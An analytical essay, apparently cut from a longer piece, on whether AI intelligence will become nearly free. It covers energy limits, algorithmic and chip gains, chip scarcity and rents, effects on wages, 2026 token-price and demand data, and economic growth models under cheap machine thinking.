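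The price of electricity isn't a permanent floor for the price of intelligence either. Better algorithms and chips get more thinking out of each kilowatt-hour, so the energy cost of a given task can keep falling even if the electricity price doesn't. Robots that can build data centres could presumably build power stations too. But data centres could bid up the price of electricity if their demand grew faster than the supply.

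### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, must release heat of at least

*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires a compensating increase in disorder elsewhere, in the form of heat.

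Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of the other three input combinations, so the gate has lost information.

Comparing the limit with a real chip depends on how many bits an operation erases. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* puts the realistic figure at about *n* × log₂ *n* for numbers of *n* bits, which is 64 bits for a 16-bit operation. The table uses this figure, along with estimates by Ho and colleagues for the H100 and for the best possible chip built with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors.

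| | Energy per 16-bit operation | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | 1.8 × 10^-19 J | 1 |
| Best possible CMOS chip | 3.4 × 10^-15 J | about 19,000 |
| H100 | 7.1 × 10^-13 J | about 3.9 million |

Ho and colleagues put the practical limit so far above Landauer's for several reasons. Storing a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. Even a simple 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and the chip also has to charge the wires between them. Moving data takes energy too, and by their rough figures, fetching one 16-bit number from memory uses about 500 times as much as the arithmetic done on it.

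CMOS chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than the H100 before reaching their limit. This is a central estimate, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years. An hour of GPT-5's work would then need about 0.02 cents of electricity. Energy limits would not stop intelligence from becoming nearly free, but they do rule out a price of exactly zero for any computer that erases bits.

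One way around Landauer's limit is *reversible computing*, in which a machine never discards information, so its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. It needs circuits that recover most of their energy instead of losing it as heat. Ho and colleagues leave such circuits out of their estimate because using them would require substantially redesigning today's chips.

### Can the algorithmic gains last?

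Algorithms have lowered prices more than chips have, so the forecast depends heavily on whether algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Even the past rate is uncertain, since Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates of training efficiency gains that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computing needed to train a model to match an existing model's ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the post objects that the result depends mainly on a few models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. Developers can easily cut a lot of computing from a wasteful first attempt, but only once.

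The gains may also depend on ever-larger training runs. The newsletter describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the switch to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions came from using these two at a larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses whether algorithmic progress would have looked slower without the growth in data centres.

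That would be a problem for anyone trying to make a fixed ability cheaper, because they need the same result from a smaller model with less training, and methods like these lose some of their advantage as scale falls. This might be one reason why prices fall more slowly as an ability gets older. But the largest experiment used about 10^18 operations and the extrapolation extends to 100,000 times that amount, so the newsletter's author doesn't consider it conclusive.

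Better training data is a more hopeful explanation. The author notes that models improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger scale does. Distillation may also keep working after the largest models stop growing. It requires one model that can already do the job, but developers can then use that model to train as many cheaper ones as they like.

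A threefold efficiency gain every year for a decade, or about 59,000-fold in total, still looks unlikely. GPT-5 uses the equivalent of about 2 × 10^14 operations a second for work at human speed, and such a gain would reduce that to about 3.5 billion. This is about 1/300,000 of the 10^15 operations a second that Epoch AI assumes for a brain, and a small fraction of what a phone's processor can do. The brain estimate isn't a proven minimum, so such a machine might be possible, but it isn't a safe assumption for a forecast.

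The table shows how long a hundredfold fall in *N* × *c* would take at different rates.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Chips improve 49% a year | Chips don't improve |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 2-fold | 4.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| None | 11.5 years | never |

A moderate slowdown in algorithmic progress would delay a hundredfold fall in the price of intelligence by only a few years. It would be delayed by decades only if algorithmic progress almost stopped and chip progress slowed as well.

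## What could keep the price of intelligence above zero?

Better algorithms and chips lower the cost of producing AI work, but sellers don't have to charge what it costs. When something is scarce, its price depends on what buyers can earn with it. Suppose a chip costs 40 cents an hour to own and run, and in that hour can do work a person would charge $50 for. Employers save money by renting it at any rate below $50, so if they want more chips than exist, they outbid each other until the rent is close to $50. The work then costs about as much as when people did it, and the chip's owner keeps nearly all the savings.

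A company that owns its chips bears the same cost, because it could have rented them out for $50 an hour instead of using them. Economists call this forgone income the *opportunity cost*.

Chip rent falls as supply catches up. Suppose each day there are 1 million chip-hours of work worth $50 an hour, another 4 million worth $20, 20 million worth $5, and 100 million worth 50 cents. Owners rent to the highest bidders, so the least valuable work that still gets a chip sets the rent for everyone.

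| Chip-hours supplied per day | Least valuable work that gets a chip | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | $50 | $50 |
| 3 million | $20 | $20 |
| 15 million | $5 | $5 |
| 60 million | $0.50 | $0.50 |

In this example, the $50 work becomes nearly free only when supply passes 25 million chip-hours a day, 50 times the supply in the first row, even though the cost of running a chip never changes.

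Scarcity also lets chip owners, rather than buyers, keep the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm lets each chip do two hours of $50-an-hour work in one hour, buyers will pay up to $100 for an hour of chip time, and an hour of work still costs $50. The algorithm still helps end the shortage, because it doubles the work existing chips can do.

Actual rents are far below this ceiling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that one H100 running GPT-5 does almost five hours of human work in an hour, which would be worth about $240 at a $50 hourly wage. Even the low end of the estimate would make a chip-hour worth $14, but H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in October. This is probably because GPT-5 can't do most of the work people are paid $50 an hour for. If a model that could do whole jobs appeared while chips were still scarce, rents might rise a lot before they fell.

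### What happens to human wages?

While computing power is scarce, people can keep jobs that machines do better. Suppose one hour on a chip can produce either five hours' worth of engineering at $50 an hour or two hours' worth of bookkeeping at $25 an hour. Engineering earns $250 and bookkeeping $50, so engineering firms bid the chip's hourly rent up towards $250. At that rent, an hour's worth of machine bookkeeping costs $125, while a human bookkeeper, though half as fast, charges $25. Economists call this *comparative advantage*, where people do the work for which using a machine would mean giving up the most value elsewhere.

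Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage. If a chip rents for *R* an hour and does *k* hours of a person's work in that time, an employer who cares only about cost won't pay the person more than *R*/*k* an hour. For example, if a chip does two hours of a bookkeeper's work in an hour and rents for $10, the bookkeeper can't charge more than $5 an hour. If the rent falls to 50 cents, the limit falls to 25 cents.

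Robin Hanson argues that if minds could be copied onto computers, wages would fall to about the cost of running a copy. Once someone has a working computer copy of a skilled person, making another costs almost nothing. If a copy earns more than its hardware and electricity cost, its owner can profit by running one more, and the extra copies push down pay for that kind of work until the profit is gone. A person who does the same work has to accept that wage too, though it may be far too low to live on.

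The argument depends on an *elastic* supply of machine workers, meaning that a small increase in pay brings many more of them. Software supply is already elastic, but chip supply isn't yet. Hanson's conclusion therefore applies once the chip shortage ends, while comparative advantage protects wages best during the shortage.

Wages could also rise where machines can't do the work. *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury* (Danco, 2025), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applies the *Baumol effect* to AI. When productivity jumps in one industry, pay rises in others because they compete for the same workers. If someone can earn $150 an hour installing air conditioning in data centres, a homeowner has to match that to get a repair. But this depends on there being enough well-paid work that only people can do. A machine that met the stronger definition of AGI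 would still leave physical work to people, until robots could do it too.

These wage changes make it important to separate a low price in dollars from a low price relative to a wage:

| Illustration | AI price for an hour's work | Human wage | AI price as share of wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.00 | $50 | 2% |
| AI gets cheaper | $0.40 | $50 | 0.8% |
| Wages double, AI price unchanged | $1.00 | $100 | 1% |
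| Wages fall to the cost of AI | $0.40 | $0.40 | 100% |

In the last row, AI costs as little in dollars as in the second, but it never looks cheap next to a human worker because wages have fallen too. A research laboratory with a fixed budget can buy the same amount of thinking in both cases. This is another reason to keep comparing the price of AI with the wage from before the competition began, although someone who lives on wages will care much more about the new wage.

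### Token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose

Token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose, as Phillips reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, although chips that old normally lose value. The figures come from Ornn Data via a16z, which invests in AI companies and has an interest in showing strong demand.

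Some buyers couldn't get chips even when they offered high prices. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer in China who offered 100,000 yuan a month for an H100 server in early September and found none available. The highest rent in the company's index for the region was 87,000 yuan.

*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index of token prices by the data company Silicon Data fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to under $1 in October. A second index, from the corporate-card company Ramp, covers what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and it fell 48% from its peak in late February. YipitData, a market-data vendor, found a fall of only 6% in the first five months of the year, so much of the decline seems to have come after May.

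Both trends are possible because chip rent is only one part of what determines a token's price. Customers moved to smaller models, and agents increased the share of cheap cached tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic also cut prices to compete with each other. In Ramp's data, frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September (Roytburg, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, 2026). The indexes record a switch to a cheaper model as a fall in price, so they don't measure the price of fixed performance.

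Investors may also be paying part of the cost of tokens. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic. Those losses include research and share-based pay, so they don't prove that either company sells tokens below cost. But a company that pays more for chips while charging less for tokens needs large efficiency gains to sustain this.

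### Jevons's paradox

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the amount of coal each task needed. When using a resource more efficiently increases its total use, the effect is called *Jevons's paradox*. Efficiency gains in AI could likewise create enough new demand to keep chips scarce.

The outcome depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity ε is constant, use is proportional to *P*^(−ε) and spending to *P*^(1−ε), where *P* is the price. The table shows what happens when better algorithms cut the price of tokens by two-thirds.

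| Elasticity | Token use multiplied by | Spending multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 421 | 140 |
| 1.6 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The last column also shows how the number of chips needed changes if rents stay the same and each chip produces three times as many tokens. Better algorithms make chips scarcer if the elasticity is above 1 and leave chips idle if it is below 1.

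In June 2026 the paradox seemed to hold. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. By November the paradox looked much weaker. A Chinese-language report, 聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), gives figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. Token use there had grown 44-fold during the year and spending 7.6-fold, which implies the average price fell 83%. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity dropped from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter, then to 1.2 so far in the fourth quarter.

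Flat spending as the price falls means an elasticity near 1. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, but at zero a lower price would not increase token use, and use was still growing fast. OpenRouter's own explanation is that demand remains strong and buyers have become more efficient.

Other evidence suggests an elasticity near 1. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an economics paper that uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, estimates short-run elasticities just above 1 and concludes that Jevons's paradox has limited scope. Ramp's customers spent 42% more on tokens in July. Their token use kept growing after that, but their spending grew only 1.5% across August and September and 1.65% in October.

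#### What OpenRouter's data can show

OpenRouter records what people actually pay across many competing models, which list prices can't show, but it is a small part of the market. Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, writes in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that the company processed 164 trillion tokens a week in late September at an average of 14 cents per million. That comes to about $23 million a week. Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or around $630 million a week.

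OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Open-weight models process about 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, while a large company may first have to deal with a contract and a security review.

The bigger problem is that a ratio between growth in use and a fall in price isn't a true elasticity, because use also grew for other reasons during the year, including better models, new customers and the spread of agents. According to Inc. Russia, agents' token use on OpenRouter grew 14-fold after early February, against 2.8-fold for people, and more than 85% of agents' tokens were cached. An agent that rereads its own notes adds many tokens without doing much more work. The early figure of 5.5 therefore probably overstates how strongly buyers respond to price, and some of the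 later fall may just reflect slower adoption of agents.

A discount on two OpenAI models came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra during the discounts of July and August, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at list price. Most of OpenAI's gain in market share came from other developers' models. A price cut can therefore increase demand for one seller's models much more than it increases total demand.

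Limited human attention may also be holding back demand. Ramp's economists reasoned that if agents worked without people, a growing share of their use would fall on weekends. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. Employees apparently still start and supervise most of the work, and cheaper tokens don't give them more hours to do it.

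### Memory, power and finance

A chip shortage can start in any part of the supply chain. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Inc. Russia reports that the memory manufacturer Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028. More efficient models can ease the shortage, but long agent sessions add to it because the system must keep each agent's earlier text in memory.

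Electricity accounts for only about 6% of a chip's rent, but it can still limit supply because chips can't run without it. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* argues that builders can't expand power grids fast enough to match the growth in computing. In the United States, Phillips points to rising borrowing costs and to opposition to data centre construction, which became an issue in the November 2026 elections.

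Finance seems less of an immediate limit, though that could change. In August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion. But in June it had projected that the capital spending of five large American technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing. Lenders may become less willing to lend if token spending stays flat.

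### How much extra can the best model cost?

A seller with no close competitor can charge more than its costs even when chips are plentiful. According to Ramp's data, businesses in early September paid Anthropic an effective 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents, and Anthropic had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thinks Anthropic probably has some of this pricing power but that it is weakening. He also says a new model can move billions of dollars of business between providers from one month to the next.

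The best models carry a price premium that is large compared with their advantage in ability. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that mid-tier models offer 90% of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost. On OpenRouter, open-weight models account for 60% of tokens but 26% of spending, so an average token from a closed model costs about four times as much.

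Paying more for the best model can make sense when a small advantage could decide who wins. If a company has $10 million at stake in a lawsuit, a model that raises its chance of winning by one percentage point over the next-best model is worth $100,000 more, however cheap the next-best model is. The other side may reason the same way. This competition could keep the best models expensive indefinitely, because one model will always be the best and rival companies can't all own it.

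Most research differs from a lawsuit because a laboratory that needs a calculation can use last year's model if it gets the calculation right. The premium for the newest models therefore probably won't stop human-level work from becoming nearly free, as long as several developers can supply that work. The premium would be a more serious obstacle if one company reached human level years before the others, or if a few companies stopped competing on price.

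### Checking, liability and regulation

Some costs of using AI don't fall with the price of tokens. Suppose a machine can design a beam for a building for 10 cents, but the law requires a licensed engineer to spend 15 minutes reviewing it at $100 an hour. The design then costs $25.10, and free AI would bring that down to $25.

Liability could also keep the price above zero. If one design in 1,000 contains an error that causes $20,000 of damage, someone has to bear an average loss of $20 per design. This cost falls only if errors become rarer or do less damage. Human engineers make mistakes too, and their fees already cover this cost. A machine that made fewer mistakes than an engineer could cost less to insure.

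Danco expects the human part of a partly automated job to command a very high wage and become a target for regulatory protection. A profession that reviews machine work has an interest in keeping its review compulsory. Such protection could keep medicine or structural engineering expensive for a long time, but it wouldn't do the same for work that no law reserves for people, such as most mathematics and software research. Some of the protected work could also move to countries with different rules.

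Sellers may take on more of these risks. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in September that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. The seller would then bear the cost of failed attempts. It could also more easily base the price on what the work is worth to the customer, which could keep prices well above cost unless a competitor undercut it.

### "Too cheap to meter"

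Altman's slogan for cheap intelligence, "too cheap to meter," began as a forecast about electricity. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, used the phrase when he told science writers what electricity would cost in their children's homes. Writers still argue about whether he meant the fission plants then under development or future fusion power, but neither has made electricity that cheap. Nuclear fuel is cheap, but the plants are very expensive to build, and customers also have to pay for the grid. AI is similar in that far more money goes to equipment than to energy.

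At a BlackRock infrastructure conference in 2026, Altman said OpenAI saw a future where intelligence is a utility and "people buy it from us on a meter" (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). He also said it was important to make intelligence too cheap to meter, a phrase he admitted "didn't quite work" for energy. The two statements are compatible if metering comes first and abundance later. So far, metered pricing is common, and metered use brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

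Intelligence that is "too cheap to meter" could still have a price. A seller can charge a flat monthly fee when measuring each customer's use isn't worth the trouble, as many internet providers do. That works for a chatbot because a person can read only so many answers in a day. It is harder with agents because one customer could run 10,000 of them all night. If the seller doesn't charge for extra use, it has to ration it in some other way. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* gives an example from China, where a leading AI app made free users who reached their limit wait a week before continuing.

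### How long can a shortage last?

High rents encourage companies to build more chips and data centres. Phillips cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that the largest American cloud companies are on track for $800 billion of capital spending in 2026, with a forecast of $1.1 trillion for 2027. Unlike land in central London, chips need not stay scarce, so competition should eventually bring their rent down towards the cost of making and running them.

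The supply of computing capacity won't catch up with demand within months, because a new chip factory or power station takes years to build. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, as expecting capacity shortages in 2026 and 2027 and already seeing "striking" demand for 2028. Jassy has an interest in saying so because Amazon sells that capacity, but Micron's forecast of tight memory supply covers much the same period. It therefore seems quite likely that computing capacity will stay expensive to rent until about 2028, unless demand drops.

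Whether the shortage lasts much longer depends on how fast supply grows relative to demand. Suppose human-level AI has just reached wage parity, and scarcity alone sets its price. If demand has a constant elasticity ε, a hundredfold fall in price requires the supply of machine work to grow by a factor of 100^ε. Suppose also that each year the number of chips doubles and algorithms improve threefold, so the supply of machine work grows sixfold.

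| Elasticity of demand for machine work | Growth in supply needed | Years at sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40-fold | 2.1 |
| 1.2 | 250-fold | 3.1 |
| 2 | 10,000-fold | 5.1 |
| 5.5 | 100 billion-fold | 14 |

Nobody knows the elasticity of demand for machines that can do whole jobs. It could be well above the 1.2 that OpenRouter measured for tokens, because such machines wouldn't need employees to start and supervise them. The more new uses people find for cheap intelligence, the longer its price will take to fall. But an elasticity as high as 5.5 would be odd over such a wide range of prices. In this example, if the elasticity is 2 or below, the shortage delays nearly free intelligence by about five years at most. The delay would be longer if supply grew more slowly, or if demand kept rising for reasons other than price.

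If companies spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 and customers' spending stays flat, there may instead be too many chips. The owner of an idle H100 is better off renting it out for anything above the cost of electricity, about 17.5 cents an hour, than leaving it switched off. A glut could therefore push rents far below the full cost of a chip, even without robots or new algorithms. Rents would stay that low only until demand caught up or the chips wore out, because companies wouldn't replace them at those rents.

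## How much would output grow if thinking were nearly free?

If the price of machine thinking fell below 1% of the human wage, an economy would still need other inputs to turn ideas into goods. A drug company with unlimited free chemists would still have to make the compounds, run the trials and ship the pills. The effect on output depends on how easily extra thinking can replace those other inputs. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

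### A production function with two inputs

Let *X* be the amount of thinking and *Z* the amount of everything else, such as physical work, machines, materials and energy. The standard formula for output *Y* when σ is constant, giving the two inputs equal weight, is

*Y* = [½ × *X*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × *Z*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to *Y* = 2*XZ*/(*X* + *Z*). The same formula gives the average speed of a journey if you travel the first half of the distance at speed *X* and the second half at speed *Z*. Even if the first half takes no time, your average speed is only 2*Z*, because the second half takes as long as before.

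The table starts from *X* = *Z* = 1 and increases only the thinking.

| Thinking (*X*) | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 1.35 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*XZ*). Output has no ceiling, but getting ten times as much output takes a hundred times as much thinking. At an elasticity above 1, an economy could produce output from thinking alone, with no physical inputs, which is hard to believe for food or housing.

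If the price of thinking falls by 99% and people keep spending the same total on it, they get 100 times as much. With σ = 0.5, output rises by 98%, and making thinking completely free would add only another 1%. So if σ is well below 1, whether the price of thinking reaches zero makes little difference to output. A tenfold fall in price would already produce most of the gain.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

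The gains run out because thinking becomes a smaller part of the economy as it gets cheaper. In the example with σ = 0.5, thinking initially earns half of all income. Its share falls to 9% when there is ten times as much thinking, and to 1% when there is 100 times as much. At that point, another 10% increase in thinking raises output by only about 0.1%. This is the growth side of *Baumol's cost disease*, in which industries with fast productivity growth shrink as a share of the economy, so the slow industries increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

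The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. In their model, as summarised in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), AI that automates research could speed up growth or even cause a singularity. But growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete, if the remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve.

Charles Jones now calls such tasks "weak links". His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is a computer that inverts matrices at great speed while a person still has to choose the matrix and the hypothesis. In the published version, *AI and Our Economic Future*, he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million times as productive.

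Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. For all cognitive work, they assume a share of one third, half of labour's share. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.3, their main assumption, they put the gain at 18%, though the formula gives 19%.

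The software figure understates what AI could do because it counts only the work that software does today. A machine that can write any program for free will also take over tasks in banks, hospitals and law firms. The estimate for cognitive work includes those tasks, and the estimated gain is still surprisingly small.

### What if people move to the remaining work?

In that calculation, the people who used to do the thinking do no other work. Erdil and Besiroglu assume instead that people and other resources move to the tasks machines can't do. In the two-input example with σ = 0.5, free thinking doubles output, and moving the former thinkers to other work doubles it again. In general, moving the freed resources multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − *s*).

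| Share of the economy made free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01x | 1.03x | 1.02x | 1.04x |
| 33% | 1.19x | 1.8x | 1.5x | 2.25x |
| 50% | 1.35x | 2.7x | 2x | 4x |
| 90% | 2.7x | 27x | 10x | 100x |
| 95% | 3.6x | 72x | 20x | 400x |

The increase in output would probably be close to the "nobody moves" columns for the first year or two, and somewhere between the columns after that. An accountant can retrain as an electrician, but not in a month, and an office building doesn't work well as a factory.

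These are one-off gains, which economists call *level effects*. Output rises to a new level and then grows no faster than before. A large enough level effect can still look like an explosion if it happens quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as 30% a year. To average that rate, a hundredfold rise would have to happen within about 17 years, and a 19% rise within eight months.

The table also shows that automating the last tasks raises output the most. With σ = 0.5 and everyone moving to the remaining tasks, automating the first tenth of all tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. If machines took over tasks at a steady pace, growth would look unremarkable for years before it surged.

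The largest estimates depend on machines being infinitely productive at the tasks they take over. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that if AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

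### How large is the elasticity?

Most published estimates measure the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and the ones cited here are all below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues, whose review of many studies supports 0.3, Oberfield and Raval, who estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and a 2025 paper by Young, which estimates about 0.4 to 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from another review.

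Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between *tasks* must be lower still. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks already automated and also automate new tasks. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour include both responses, so they are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. This is a good argument, and it suggests that Erdil and Besiroglu's range is too high for their purpose. But none of these figures measures how well human-level machine thinking can replace physical inputs, and past machines may be a poor guide to that.

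The economist William Nordhaus described a "supply-side singularity" in 2021. According to *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), his model assumes that capital becomes exponentially more productive and that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. If σ is above 1, an input that gets cheaper earns a growing share of income, because people buy so much more of it. In the earlier example with σ = 2, thinking earns 91% of income once there is 100 times as much of it. Economists can look for a growing share like this in the data.

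American data on this are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as Nordhaus's assumption would imply. But the share earned by computers, the capital that improved fastest, rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The computer figure is the better test, because capital's total share can rise when machines take over more tasks, even if σ is below 1. The computer data come from a 2024 release that misses most of the recent spending on AI data centres, so the share may have risen since.

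An elasticity above 1 can also produce unrealistic results. *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2025) studies industries that buy from each other, so a productivity gain in one lowers costs in the others. In one of its two-industry examples, where σ is 1.5, prices relative to wages reach zero once both industries are about 67% more productive. Nakano and Nishimura attribute this to the formula, which lets firms replace one input with another without limit.

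### Building the workforce

Explosive growth is easier to explain if machines can do every task, including physical ones. Human labour then no longer limits growth, and the economy can use its output to build more machine workers.

Suppose output is *Y* = *B* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *B* is what each dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. If people save a share *s* of output (a different *s* from the cost share above) and machines wear out at a rate δ, the economy grows at *s* × *B* − δ. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with 20% saving, 5% wear and $2.50 worth of machines for each dollar of yearly output, so *B* is 0.4 and growth is 3%. Full automation would not speed up growth unless it raised *B*. If *B* doubled, growth would be 11%, and if *B* rose fivefold, it would be 35%.

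If machines do only part of the work, saving more can't keep output growing forever when σ is 1, as in the formula *Y* = √(*XZ*). Four times as many machines produce only twice as much output, but four times as many wear out each year, so eventually all the investment goes into replacing old machines. *The Economics of p(doom)* explains that accumulating capital can sustain growth by itself only if σ is above 1, and in some models well above it. If human labour were no longer needed, the paper predicts that growth would rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which it puts at 20% to 30% a year.

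Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap a machine worker would have to be. Their model has no technological progress. People save a share *s* of output and invest it in ordinary capital and in AI workers, each of which costs *c* dollars to build and does as much as an average American worker. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimate *c* at $15,000, assuming that AI needs as much computing power as the brain and that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. A saving rate of 20% is then enough. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, *c* is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce.

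The formula implies that the growth rate is proportional to *s* × *c*^(−0.7), so making machine workers ten times cheaper makes the growth rate about five times higher. In this model, unlike the earlier ones, the price of intelligence has a large effect on growth.

| Cost of one machine worker | Growth per year at 20% saving |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $100,000 | 8% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $2,000 | about 120% |

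The last row is the rough cost of the chips for one GPT-5 "digital worker", using Epoch AI's central estimate and a price of $30,000 per H100. It would apply only if GPT-5 could do whole jobs, and it leaves out the time needed to build factories and the rise in chip prices from the added demand.

The $100,000 row is more informative because it shows how the price of robots could limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of *c*, but they mention that an industrial robot system for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every machine worker needed a body at that price, growth would be about 8% a year even if thinking were free. Many jobs need no body, and robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them. Still, once thinking costs a few thousand dollars per worker, further growth depends mostly on the price of robots.

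Doubling the number of workers can double output without making anyone richer, if the new workers consume as much as they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this objection but reply that AI workers could raise living standards for a while without any new technology. In most countries, output would rise by orders of magnitude if everyone lived as the richest residents already do.

### Output that becomes unbounded in finite time

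*Data-Driven Automation* predicts more than steady fast growth. In its model, machines learn a task from data that the economy produces as a by-product of doing the task. More data makes machines more productive, which raises output and so produces more data.

This loop is weak when the stock of capital is fixed. If tasks are complements (σ below 1), machines eventually take over almost all of them, but the share left to people takes longer to halve each time. Growth stays finite. Comparative advantage leaves people some tasks that machines could do.

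The result changes when people can save and build more capital. The productivity of capital then rises as a power of output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. For example, if productivity rises with the square root of output and wear is negligible, the growth rate doubles each time output quadruples, and each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next ones take 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and output passes every finite level within 40 years.

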